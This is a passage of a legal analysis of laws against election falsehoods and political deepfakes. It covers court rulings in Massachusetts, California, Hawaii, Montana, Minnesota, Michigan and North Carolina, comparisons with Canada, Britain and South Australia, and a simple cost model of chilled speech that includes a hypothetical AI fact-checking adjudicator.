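Defamation law poses a problem for this argument because it relies on the same actual malice rule, and a politician can use a weak defamation suit to harass a critic. Driehaus's suit against the List lasted until 2015, and he lost. If the burden of answering a complaint is enough reason to strike down an election falsehood law, it is not obvious why politicians should still be able to sue for defamation. The best answer is probably that the state gives the accuser less support in a defamation suit. Only the person whose reputation is at stake can sue, and no official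 announces a preliminary view of the case within days, just before people vote. This would make the public finding of probable cause a bigger part of the problem than Beam's emphasis on the moment of filing suggests.

### A radio ad in Massachusetts

Massachusetts enforced its law through the ordinary criminal courts, with no elections commission to find probable cause. In October 2014 a political action committee distributed brochures attacking Brian Mannal, a state representative running for re-election.

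A political committee's brochures said that Mannal had "chosen convicted felons over the safety of our families" and wanted to use tax money to pay lawyers like himself to help convicted sex offenders, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Melissa Lucas* (2015). Two weeks before the election, Mannal applied for a criminal complaint against Melissa Lucas, the committee's chairwoman. He held a press conference to announce it and put out a notice suggesting that the brochures "could put her behind bars."

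Six days later, Lucas asked the court to dismiss the application, but the court set the hearing for after the election. Meanwhile, the committee held back a radio advertisement in which a mother criticized Mannal's bills on GPS monitoring of sex offenders and on their access to publicly funded lawyers. Mannal won by 205 votes, a margin small enough that the advertisement might have changed the result. In December a clerk-magistrate, a court official who decides whether criminal charges may go ahead, charged Lucas with two counts.

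The state's lawyers then told the high court that the brochures were opinion, which the law did not cover, and asked it to end the case on that ground. The court declined. Mannal had already used the application to discredit the brochures and keep the advertisement off the air, and another candidate could do the same to another speaker. Anyone could chill political speech, the court wrote, "by virtue of the process itself." It also observed that the clerk-magistrate had evidently not found the line between fact and opinion obvious. The court struck down the law under the free speech guarantee in the state's constitution, so the decision binds only Massachusetts.

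This case involved no commission, so the chill cannot have come from the peculiarities of Ohio's system. A candidate could chill speech with only a credible threat of prosecution, a friendly press and an election held before the hearing.

### When silence is cheaper

A simple model captures the judges' reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that someone files a complaint about a statement, *C* the burden of answering it (legal fees, lost campaign time and bad publicity), and *V* the value the speaker gets from making the statement. A speaker who weighs these will stay silent when *p* × *C* exceeds *V*.

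Suppose a small citizens' group values a true but contentious leaflet at $500 and sees a 10 percent chance of a complaint that would cost $10,000 to answer. The expected cost is $1,000, so the group drops the leaflet. It would go ahead only if the chance of a complaint fell below 5 percent or the cost of answering one fell below $5,000. These numbers are invented, but legal fees alone could be substantial. The Minnesota group spent more than $1,900 on lawyers.

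If the group also faced a $5,000 fine and a 5 percent chance of wrongly losing its case, its expected cost would rise by only $25 (10 percent of 5 percent of $5,000). An actual malice requirement that cut the chance of wrongly losing to 1 percent would save the group $20, and it still would not distribute the leaflet. This illustrates Beam's point that safeguards that improve the final verdict do little for a speaker whose main cost is going through the case.

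By the same arithmetic, the laws can fail to deter a liar. A well-funded campaign might value a false advertisement at $20,000 and expect a complaint half the time. With an even chance of losing and paying the fine, a complaint would cost it $12,500 on average. The expected cost of running the advertisement is half that, or $6,250, so the campaign runs it. A billboard company that would make $300 from an advertisement would turn it down if it faced the same risk as the small group, because it shares the danger but has little interest in the message. That is a reasonable explanation of what happened to the List's billboard.

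The model leaves out several things. A small chance of prison may deter a speaker far more than its expected cost suggests, and the Ohio Attorney General thought the threat of prosecution could terrify a lone blogger. A true leaflet may also be worth much more to voters than the $500 it is worth to the group, so the public loses more than the group does when the group stays silent. Most importantly, the chance of a complaint varies between speakers. One complaint a week is very few for a whole state's campaign speech, so most Ohio speakers probably had little to fear. The risk fell mainly on people who attacked a candidate who had a lawyer and a close race, and their speech was likely to matter most.

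An AI adjudicator would change these costs. If a state agency's model checked every advertisement privately, a truthful speaker would pay almost nothing to be checked. The main cost would come from false positives, meaning true or lawful statements that the model wrongly flagged as false. With a 2 percent chance of a false positive and a $10,000 cost to undo it, the group's expected cost would be $200, and it would publish its leaflet. At 10 percent, the expected cost would again be $1,000, and the group would not publish. If opponents could still demand a public review of any statement, speakers would also bear the old cost of answering complaints.

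### How much speech was lost?

The model shows how these laws could chill speech, but it cannot show how much speech they suppressed. Critics have long complained that courts assert chilling effects without measuring them. *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, by the law professor Leslie Kendrick, examines rules that make liability depend on a speaker's state of mind, such as actual malice. Courts usually justify these rules by saying that without them people would hold back valuable speech. Kendrick found that justification unsatisfactory and called the empirical claims behind it "unpersuasive empirical guesswork."

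The criticism has some merit in the election cases. Beam faulted Minnesota for relying on "common sense" to show that false statements change elections, yet his own account of how speakers would react to the law also rested largely on common sense. The legal reason for this inconsistency is that strict scrutiny requires the government, not the speaker, to prove its case. Someone designing an AI system has no such rule, and needs to know how much harm both false statements and chilled speech cause.

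The court records document three instances of silence: the billboard company's refusal, the Coalition's unsent email and the Massachusetts radio advertisement. The evidence for the last two comes from groups that were suing and had a reason to stress their own fear. The billboard is better evidence because the company had no stake in the lawsuit and gave up business. But three examples don't show how common such decisions were. A better test would compare campaign advertising in Ohio before and after the 2014 ruling with advertising over the same period in states whose laws did not change. None of the opinions relied on such a comparison.

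Bedi (2021), in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect*, studied a different kind of speech, online restaurant reviews. He had people write reviews under broader or narrower versions of a real social media company's restriction on posts, then compared the reviews using text analysis and the judgments of outside readers. Broader restrictions changed the writing more, as the theory predicts, but people wrote in a more positive tone while giving the same overall message. Bedi concluded that the chilling effect exists but may matter much less than courts assume, and might even be useful if it makes people more civil.

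This experiment is the closest evidence here to a private platform's situation, because it involved a company's rule. It is a weaker guide to election laws. Restaurant reviewers do not face legal bills, criminal charges or an opponent who wants them silenced, so the experiment left out most of what made the Ohio and Massachusetts complaints burdensome. It also examined what people wrote, so it provides little evidence about people who would have decided to write nothing.

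Bedi's distinction between tone and message may also be hard to apply to campaigns. A reviewer can describe a bad meal more gently and still warn people away from the restaurant. But if the List had replaced "taxpayer-funded abortion" with a careful sentence about which federal subsidies might reach which insurance plans, it would have dropped the accusation it wanted voters to hear.

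## When is a ban on deceptive content too vague?

A speaker can weigh the risk of a complaint only if she can tell which statements the law forbids. If a law is too unclear for that, a court may strike it down for vagueness, even if it serves a good purpose. This rule comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law.

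The vagueness doctrine has two parts, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces through the Supreme Court's decisions. Fair notice requires that a person of ordinary intelligence be able to tell what the law prohibits. The rule against arbitrary enforcement requires that the law guide officials closely enough to keep them from simply pursuing people they dislike.

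Cincinnati, for example, once made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passers-by. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in 1971 because conduct that annoys some people does not annoy others. People on the sidewalk could not know whether they were breaking the law, and police could arrest any group they found annoying. A law with one of these problems usually has the other, but not always. A ban on any sign that an inspector has marked with a red sticker tells people exactly which signs are banned, yet the inspector can still choose whose signs to mark.

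Courts do not expect perfect clarity, even from laws that restrict speech. But they hold these laws to a stricter standard than others, because people who are unsure what a law prohibits will also avoid speech that it allows.

Appeals courts struck down the Ohio and Minnesota laws because they were not narrowly tailored, not because they were vague. The laws' main terms were fairly clear, and the actual malice requirement helped with notice, because someone who knows that her statement is false hardly needs another warning. Ohio's law did leave speakers guessing, but mostly because the political claims it applied to were unclear. Vagueness mattered more in recent challenges to state laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered by software, of things that did not happen.

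### A phrase with two meanings

The Affordable Care Act gave people tax credits to help them buy private insurance, including plans that covered abortion. It required insurers to keep that federal money separate and to pay for most abortions with customers' own payments. Because of this rule, the billboard's claim about Driehaus is false, or at least badly misleading, if "taxpayer-funded abortion" means that federal money pays for the procedure, but true if it means that federal money helps people buy insurance that covers it.

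An official who rules on the billboard must first decide what it means, and that choice decides the case. An AI adjudicator would have to make the same choice, and if it answered only "false," readers would not see which meaning it had chosen. The actual malice rule should protect a speaker who sincerely intends the meaning that makes the statement true, but the List still received a finding of probable cause.

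Courts face the same difficulty in defamation cases, because only a statement of fact can be defamatory. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court asked whether a statement asserts or implies something that evidence could prove false. Adding "in my opinion" to an accusation does not protect the speaker if the accusation implies facts. Exaggeration that nobody would take literally is protected. In 1970, the Court ruled for a newspaper that had reported citizens calling a developer's bargaining position "blackmail", because no reader would have thought they were accusing him of a crime.

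*Milkovich* also shows how hard the line is to apply. After a brawl at an Ohio high school wrestling match, a newspaper columnist wrote that the coach and the school superintendent had lied about it under oath. In the superintendent's lawsuit, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the column was opinion. But four years later, in the coach's lawsuit, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the accusation was factual, because one could compare what the coach had said at two hearings. Ohio's court later held that the state constitution separately protects opinion. Its test looks at the specific words, whether they are verifiable, the surrounding text and the wider setting. In 1995 it used that test to protect a columnist who had accused a state senate candidate of gay-bashing.

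By any of these tests, the claim that Driehaus voted for the Act is factual, and anyone can check it against the roll call. The description of what he voted for is partly fact and partly a judgment about what counts as funding. Campaign claims often combine a recorded vote with a loaded account of what the vote did. A fabricated recording seems to avoid this problem, because a candidate either spoke the words or did not, and several states wrote laws on that theory.

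### California's AB 2839

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name Mr. Reagan, released a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice criticized her. The same year, California passed AB 2839, which applied to people who spread deceptive election media, and a companion law, AB 2655, which applied to large platforms.

AB 2839 covered audio and visual media that someone had intentionally made or altered digitally so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The law banned spreading such media if it showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something they had not, and if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. It also covered fake depictions of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result.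 Satirists could avoid liability only by labeling the media as manipulated.

Kohls sued, and Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law in October 2024. The satirical news site the Babylon Bee and another humorist later joined the case. In August 2025 Mendez ruled for all of them in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters had received robocalls that appeared to come from President Biden and told them not to vote.

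But Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint, which courts treat as worse than singling out a subject. It punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help her. A fabricated video of a candidate pulling a child from a river would have been legal, while one of her walking past the child would not. Mendez held that a law with this defect fails even if a better law could ban some of the same speech. He also objected that candidates could post deepfakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer, and that broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages. In 2007, Johnson had criticized Washington's law for similarly favoring candidates who talked about themselves.

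Mendez thought the law departed most from tradition in who could sue. Only the injured person can bring a defamation case, but under AB 2839 the government or anyone who received the media could ask a court to stop its distribution. A recipient could also claim damages and legal fees, even from someone who had only reposted the media. Mendez wrote that this let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar", and he cited the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in the List's case on the danger of malicious complaints. California's law was in one way harsher than Ohio's, because complainants could go straight to court.

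Vagueness was a separate ground for striking down the law. Mendez objected to the phrase "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate" and to similar wording about media that might "falsely undermine confidence" in a result. He said both depend on value judgments. For example, a satirist's AI video of a candidate calling for open borders may please her base and offend everyone else, so whether it harms her depends on who sees it. The word "annoying" in Cincinnati's ordinance had the same problem.

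The state's lawyers gave Mendez further evidence that the law was vague. In 2024 they told him that a voter might have thought the Harris video was real. In 2025 they argued that the plaintiffs' parodies fell outside the law because they did not purport to be authentic records. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether the law covered the Harris video, they took no position. If the state could not say whether the law covered the video that started the lawsuit, other people were unlikely to know whether it covered theirs.

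An AI adjudicator would have the same trouble with "electoral prospects". It could give the same answer to the same video every time, which would leave officials less room for favoritism. But the answer would still be a forecast of how different groups of voters would react, and a speaker trying to obey the law would have to guess that forecast.

Mendez barred California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839, but only against the named plaintiffs.

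### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's law, Act 191 of 2024, avoided some of California's mistakes. It applied to media that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot question, so as written it covered flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. It also let fewer kinds of private parties sue: the person depicted, a candidate, or an organization representing voters likely to be deceived. A first offense was usually a petty misdemeanor, and the state's Campaign Spending Commission could impose fines. The ban ran from February of each election year to the general election. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* on January 30, 2026, three days before it was due to resume.

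The Babylon Bee brought this case with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with messages such as "Free speech is cancelled". She did not post them because she was unwilling to add a disclaimer or risk a penalty.

Act 191 banned distributing deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk of harming" a candidate's reputation or chances, or of "changing the voting behavior of voters". Park found this standard vague under both parts of the vagueness doctrine. Speakers had to assess the risk themselves, without a clear, objective standard. Enforcement agencies would judge the same risk by their own values and biases, and could end up targeting particular viewpoints.

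The state argued that the recklessness requirement limited the law, but Park thought it made things worse. Recklessness under Ohio's law meant disregarding whether a statement was true. Under Hawaii's, it meant disregarding the risk of changing how people vote, which nearly every political message is meant to do. So although a recklessness requirement protects honest speakers in a defamation case, Hawaii's gave satirists almost no protection.

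Some of the other terms were very broad. The Act covered media made with "digital technology", an undefined term that could include any small change to a photograph. It also covered sending such media "by any means", which the state's lawyer conceded included a private message seen by only one person. But a law can be broad without being vague. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii and California, had ruled in 2015 that the state's definition of an advertisement was precise enough, and Park took its broad wording at face value.

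She also doubted that the law was as neutral as it looked. Candidates don't sue over fakes that win them votes, so in practice the law would be enforced only against critics. Breyer worried about the same unfairness in *Alvarez*.

Park, like Mendez in California, had already found that the law failed strict scrutiny, so vagueness was an additional reason. Unlike Mendez, she did not limit her order to the plaintiffs. Both are trial judges, so their rulings do not bind judges elsewhere.

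### Montana and Minnesota

Montana's 2025 law restricted content based on the speaker's purpose rather than the content's likely effect. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), it applied to AI-generated content that depicted a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either or otherwise deceive a voter. Campaigns had to include a disclaimer if they ran such advertisements within 60 days of an election.

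Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government, sent mailers with AI-altered pictures of candidates. Some showed candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins to symbolize bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump to criticize a vote on gas taxes. This description comes from *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who began investigating.

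Nobody would mistake the gas pump picture for a photograph of a real event. The picture with the pride flags is harder to judge, because a candidate might well have held one. It was false if a voter took it as a record of a real event, but it was fair or unfair comment if the voter took it as a symbol of a voting record. Like the phrase "taxpayer-funded abortion", the picture had two meanings, even though anyone could show that a computer had made it.

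The bill's sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, defended the law by saying "It just requires disclosure," according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. The rulings in California and Hawaii had already rejected a version of that argument. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke", and Park agreed. California's required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos.

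Just before the August 2026 hearing, the commissioner said he would dismiss the three complaints, but Judge Susan Watters ruled that the case could continue. On September 16 she blocked the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee. *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a summary by the case tracker AI Challenge Watch, reports that she found the law content-based, viewpoint-based and not narrowly tailored. The plaintiffs had also argued that the law was vague, but the summary mentions no ruling on that. The order is preliminary and protects only the plaintiffs, so the law remains in force for everyone else in Montana.

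Minnesota can still enforce its deepfake law. The state passed it in 2023 and amended it the next year. It is now a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a state representative who had reposted his Harris video. Their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) called its terms vague and overbroad.

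Kohls and Franson lost the first round of their challenge to Minnesota's political deepfake ban on grounds other than vagueness. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to block the law while the case continued (*Kohls v. Ellison*, Colloton 2026). The panel held that Kohls could not sue because the law did not cover his video, which had the word "parody" in its title. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

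In March, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) asked the court to rehear the case, objecting that the statute has no exception for a title and that the title does not appear in the video itself. The objection is fair, because someone who sees a copy may never see the title. The ruling on Kohls also fits poorly with the Supreme Court's 2014 decision that let Susan B. Anthony List sue, since a Minnesota prosecutor might disagree with Kohls about what counts as parody.

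The social media company X is also suing over the Minnesota law. In July 2025 a judge paused X's constitutional claims during Kohls's appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December another ruling dismissed X's claim under Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state's attorney general asked for dismissal, arguing that X had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, as reported in Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. By then, no court had decided in either suit whether the law is constitutional.

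### Why a checkable fact has not been enough

The states' best argument is that whether a recording is fabricated is a checkable fact, not an opinion. California relied on this argument when it told Mendez that AB 2839 covered only media that purports to be an authentic record of real events. People can argue about what the words on a billboard about taxpayer-funded abortion mean, but investigators can often establish that a recording of a candidate is fake by finding the original footage or examining the file. The argument also has some support in *Alvarez*, where five of the nine justices were willing to allow at least some laws against lies about easily checked facts.

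Bans on deceptive election content have failed so far mainly because states could not ban content just for being checkably false. Alvarez's lie about his medal was as easy to check as any recording, and the Supreme Court still required something more than falsity. States therefore added a harm requirement, but they defined harm as a likely effect on a candidate or on voters. Judges Mendez and Park found these predictions vague, and in California the harm requirement also made the law one-sided. A law without the requirement would be clearer, but it would also punish fakes that hurt nobody. A law that required proof of actual harm would resemble defamation law, which already exists and seldom produces a verdict before an election.

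The definitions also depended on the audience, since they included whether a reasonable person would believe a recording as well as whether software had made it. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' satirical videos for real ones, and Park noted that readers had taken Babylon Bee headlines for news. A joke could therefore become illegal if enough people took it seriously. Even if an AI system detected every fabricated recording without error, its results would not show whether viewers would be fooled or whether a candidate would lose votes.

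Breyer's milder test from *Alvarez* did not help the states either. California agreed that strict scrutiny applied, and Park applied it in the Hawaii case. The states then had to prove that less restrictive measures would fail, and Mendez and Park both thought they had not. In the California case, Mendez pointed to existing defamation laws and fact-checking tools, and he suggested some narrower ways to write the law.

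The rulings' evidence is weakest on whether counterspeech would work. Experts for both states said that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. Hawaii's expert granted that teaching people to recognize fakes would help, but at a higher cost than a ban. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written falsehoods also spread quickly, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces how far false claims travel. Park acknowledged this conflict but found that counterspeech "appears to be a viable" alternative. She could do so because the state had the burden of proof, but that does not make it likely that a correction would catch up with a fake recording released the night before a vote.

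## Which laws against election falsehoods have survived?

The rulings against election falsehood laws left nearly all of America's many laws against lying in place. When the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act in 2012, Justice Breyer examined other laws against false statements to work out why they were less dangerous. They included laws against fraud, defamation, perjury, lying to government officials, hoaxes about crimes and disasters, impersonating an official, and trademark infringement.

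### What ordinary laws against lying require

Breyer found that almost all of these laws require something besides a lie. Someone suing for fraud typically has to show that the false statement was material, that she relied on it, and that it injured her. Defamation law covers statements of a kind that damage a particular person's reputation. Perjury covers only material statements made under oath, and laws against lying to officials usually cover only material lies that are likely to interfere with a government department's work. Trademark law applies mainly to commerce, and normally only when customers are likely to be confused.

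A man who falsely tells his neighbors that he is a surgeon commits no crime, but he commits fraud if he tells a patient the same thing and takes her money. A fact-checker, human or AI, would rate both statements false. The second is fraud because the patient relied on it and lost money, and someone has to prove the reliance and loss with other evidence.

Breyer doubted that lawmakers could easily write such limits into laws about politics. He reasoned that a political lie is more likely to change what people do, but also more dangerous to prosecute. He cited two lower-court rulings upholding narrow rules in political settings, without endorsing either. In 1986 a Michigan court upheld a ban on campaign material that falsely claims a candidate is the incumbent. In 1997 a federal appeals court applied trademark law to a political group using another organization's name.

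The Michigan rule is similar to Ohio's ban on saying "re-elect" about someone who has never held the office. The Susan B. Anthony List did not challenge that ban, so the courts in its case did not decide whether the ban is constitutional.

### Lies about how to vote

Lies about voting itself seem the best candidates for a narrow election law. If a text message tells people to vote on a date after the election, anyone can check it against the official calendar, and a voter who believes it will miss her chance to vote. In a 2018 case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said in a footnote that states "may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures." The Court did not need that statement to decide the case, so lower courts have had to work out what it allows states to prohibit.

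Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suggested three ways to narrow AB 2839, California's deepfake law, when he struck it down. The state could punish only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could cover only demonstrably false factual statements, such as those about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Or it could let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had harmed them.

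These drafts would require very different evidence. A prosecutor could quickly prove that a polling date was wrong, but to prove actual interference she would have to find people who stayed home because of the message. Mendez wrote only that such changes "might" bring the law into line with the traditional exceptions to free speech, and he was not ruling on a law that included them.

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled on one such law in *People v Burkman* (2024). Before the 2020 election, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl arranged a robocall to people in Detroit's 313 area code. In the script, which the opinion reproduces, a woman calling herself Tamika Taylor warned that voting by mail would put people's details in a public database that police would use to find old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was pushing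 to use the records to track people for mandatory vaccines. In emails, the two men had discussed wanting to "hi-jack" the election and planning to send the call to Black neighborhoods in seven cities.

Michigan charged them under a statute that forbids anyone to influence or deter a voter by "bribery, menace, or other corrupt means or device." All seven justices agreed that the robocall was not a menace, because the callers did not threaten to do anything themselves. Five of them held that it did count as "other corrupt means or device," but they narrowed that phrase because it could also cover ordinary campaigning, such as a false post about a candidate. Where the offense consists only of speech that the Constitution would otherwise protect, the phrase now applies only if the speech is intentionally false, is about voting requirements or procedures, and is an attempt to deter or influence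 someone's vote.

Justice Zahra, in dissent, accused the majority of reading the statute so broadly that it became unconstitutional and then inventing a limit to save it. In his view, "corrupt means" covered only promises or threats to help or harm the voter, and the robocall contained neither. His objection is fair, since none of the narrowing words appear in the statute, and anyone who wants to know what Michigan forbids has to read the opinion.

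The case then went back to the Michigan Court of Appeals, which had to decide whether the robocall met the new test. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024), the questions included whether there was probable cause to believe that the men knew the message was false and that it related to voting procedures. Neither answer was obvious. The call predicted what other people would do with voters' information, rather than misstating a date or a deadline. A state official testified that outsiders could buy some of that information, although she knew of no police force, creditor or disease agency that had.

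The court upheld the charges in December 2024, with one judge dissenting in part, and the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Michigan Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal*, 2025). Burkman and Wohl pleaded no contest, and each received a year's probation in December 2025 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case*, 2025).

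This is the clearest American example of a state punishing an election falsehood after a high court had considered the free speech objection. But the sentence came five years after the vote. In a civil suit over the same robocall, a federal court in New York had already ordered the two men in 2020 to send every recipient a correction. That court treated the call as a threat, a theory the Michigan justices later rejected.

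### Who may vote in Minnesota?

A 2023 Minnesota law makes it a crime, within 60 days of an election, to transmit information that the speaker knows is materially false and intends to use to stop someone from voting. It expressly covers information about the time, place or manner of an election and about who is eligible to vote. Federal judge Nancy Brasel upheld the law in 2024 because she thought that requiring both knowledge and intent made it "narrowly drawn," according to Alpha News.

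The Minnesota Voters Alliance, a group concerned with election integrity, had challenged the law because of a dispute over whether felons on supervised release can vote. A Minnesota statute restores a felon's right to vote "during any period when the individual is not incarcerated." The state constitution bars felons from voting "unless restored to civil rights," as the law professor Eugene Volokh noted in Reason's *Court Partly Blocks Minnesota Law Restricting False Statements* (2026). The Alliance argues that people on supervised release have not had their civil rights restored and so still cannot vote. Anoka County's lawyers called this a verifiably false statement of Minnesota law, "as Plaintiffs well know," according to Democracy Docket's *Minnesota Law Prohibiting Election Disinformation and Voter Intimidation Upheld by Federal Judge*.

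In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit reversed Brasel's ruling and ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the Alliance and its members. Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, rejected the state's distinction between opinions about who should be able to vote, which the state accepted were protected, and false statements about who can vote. Each side relied on a real legal text to support its opinion about what the law is. The state's courts had not settled the question, because the Minnesota Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that the Alliance's members had no standing to raise it.

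Stras also explained that the law was not a ban on fraud because it applied even if no one believed the message and stayed home, as long as the speaker intended to keep someone from voting. Fraud falls outside the First Amendment because it involves that kind of reliance. Stras acknowledged that misleading voters can do serious harm, but found no long tradition of punishing false statements about voting. He read the Supreme Court's footnote to mean that states may ban misleading messages when the ban otherwise satisfies the First Amendment. The Michigan court had treated the same footnote as support for its narrower rule.

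The law then failed strict scrutiny. Minnesota already had the names and contact details of every felon under supervision, so it could have told them their rights by phone, text or email instead of prosecuting the Alliance. The law was also one-sided, because it punished an advertisement telling felons they could not vote but not one telling 16-year-olds they could. Anyone "injured" by a statement could sue, so political opponents might use the law to harass the group, as Beam had warned about the state's earlier law.

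Stras objected most strongly to a provision that let officials or injured people ask a court to block a statement in advance if there was a "reasonable basis to believe" that someone intended to break the law. A temporary order would often last through the election, after which the speech would no longer matter. Although the law failed, he rejected the claim that it was vague, since people understand ordinary words such as "impede" and "interfere."

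His reasoning could threaten even a ban on false polling dates, because such a ban would also lack a reliance requirement and depend on the message's content. But the counterspeech argument would be much weaker, because the state can reach a known list of felons but cannot identify everyone who received an anonymous text the night before an election. The ruling protects only the Alliance and its members, so Minnesota can still try to use the law against someone who sends out the wrong date.

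Michigan's narrowed law and Minnesota's statute both require a deliberate falsehood about voting and an aim of affecting votes, and neither requires proof that anybody was deceived. The cases differed mostly in the speech involved. Burkman and Wohl's emails were evidence of a scheme to hijack an election, while the Alliance had argued its position openly in opinion pieces and in court. A person or an AI system can catch a wrong date by checking an official source. On felon voting, the same check would have returned what the statute says, when the dispute was about whether the statute is valid.

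### Lies about candidates

Two justices in Washington State suggested that a law confined to defamatory lies about candidates might be constitutional. A similar law had existed in North Carolina for about 90 years. That law made it a crime to publish "derogatory reports" about a candidate to affect the candidate's chances, if the publisher knew the reports were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

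In 2020 Josh Stein, the state's attorney general, ran for re-election against Jim O'Neill, a district attorney. Juliette Grimmett, a survivor of sexual assault, said in a Stein advertisement that O'Neill had "left 1,500 rape kits on a shelf leaving rapists on the streets." A committee supporting O'Neill complained to the State Board of Elections. The board recommended no action (Welty, 2023, *News Roundup*), but prosecutors continued to pursue the case. Stein's campaign, Grimmett and the company that made the advertisement sued.

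The Fourth Circuit (2023) found that the law was probably unconstitutional. Read literally, it could punish a true statement if the speaker had been reckless about whether it was true. Even if it covered only lies, it singled out unflattering lies about political candidates. Government may punish defamation, but it may not single out defamation on a particular subject for special punishment. As Justia's *Juliette Grimmett v. Nancy Freeman* (2023) explains, the court vacated a lower judge's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction and sent the case back, so the ruling was not a final decision. Mendez later relied on it against AB 2839. Its reasoning weakens the Washington justices' suggestion, since any election law against defaming candidates has to single out candidates.

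Section 91 of the Canada Elections Act prohibited false statements about candidates and other political figures made to influence an election, but only on listed subjects. These included citizenship and claims that someone had committed a crime or was under investigation, according to Law Times' *Court hears constitutional challenge to election law prohibiting certain false statements*. The list resembles Ohio's narrow items about criminal records and professional licenses. Violators of the Canadian law faced up to five years in prison and a $50,000 fine, according to Van Geyn, in *CCF defending free speech this week against obviously unconstitutional speech law*. Van Geyn, a lawyer for the Canadian Constitution Foundation, which brought the challenge, asked whether someone could go to prison for writing that the Conservative leader Andrew Scheer had been an insurance broker.

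In 2019 Parliament removed the word "knowing" from the section. Ontario's Superior Court struck the provision down in February 2021, as Law Times' *Superior Court rules federal election misinformation law unconstitutional* (2021) reported. The government had conceded that the section limited free expression, according to Lawfare, but argued that the limit was justified. Without a knowledge requirement, the section could punish honest mistakes, which the court held was not justified. Parliament restored the requirement a few months later. No American state has found such an easy fix, because the Ohio, North Carolina and Minnesota laws already had a rule about the speaker's state of mind.

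Britain has punished lies about candidates since 1895. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 forbids making false statements of fact about a candidate's "personal character or conduct" in order to affect the election result. Speakers have a defense if they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. Courts have excluded attacks on a candidate's policies from the offense because such attacks are a normal part of campaigning.

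The best-known case began in May 2010, when the Labour minister Phil Woolas held the seat of Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes. Elwyn Watkins, his losing Liberal Democrat opponent, challenged the result before an election court of two High Court judges. In November they found that Woolas's leaflets had falsely accused Watkins of courting Muslim extremists who advocated violence, and that Woolas had not believed the accusation. They voided the election and barred him from the House of Commons for three years. In December, a court reviewing the case set aside one of the three findings against Woolas but upheld the decision to void the election. Voters chose a new member in January 2011.

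Woolas lost his seat six months after the election. The ruling came too late to help the voters who had read the leaflets, but unlike Ohio's, it could undo the result. The case also shows how hard it is to separate character from politics, since accusing a rival of courting extremists is a claim about both the votes he seeks and the kind of man he is.

### Officials who order corrections

Other governments rely on officials who can act during the campaign. South Australia's Electoral Act 1985 makes it an offense to publish an electoral advertisement containing a purported statement of fact that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent." The prosecution does not have to prove that the advertiser knew the statement was misleading, but people have a defense if they did not help decide the content and could not reasonably have known. The Electoral Commissioner can ask an advertiser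 to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction, and the state's Supreme Court can order it. That court upheld the offense in *Cameron v Becker* (1995). An independent official judges the truth of the political claim first, which American judges distrust, but if the advertiser refuses the request, the dispute goes to court.

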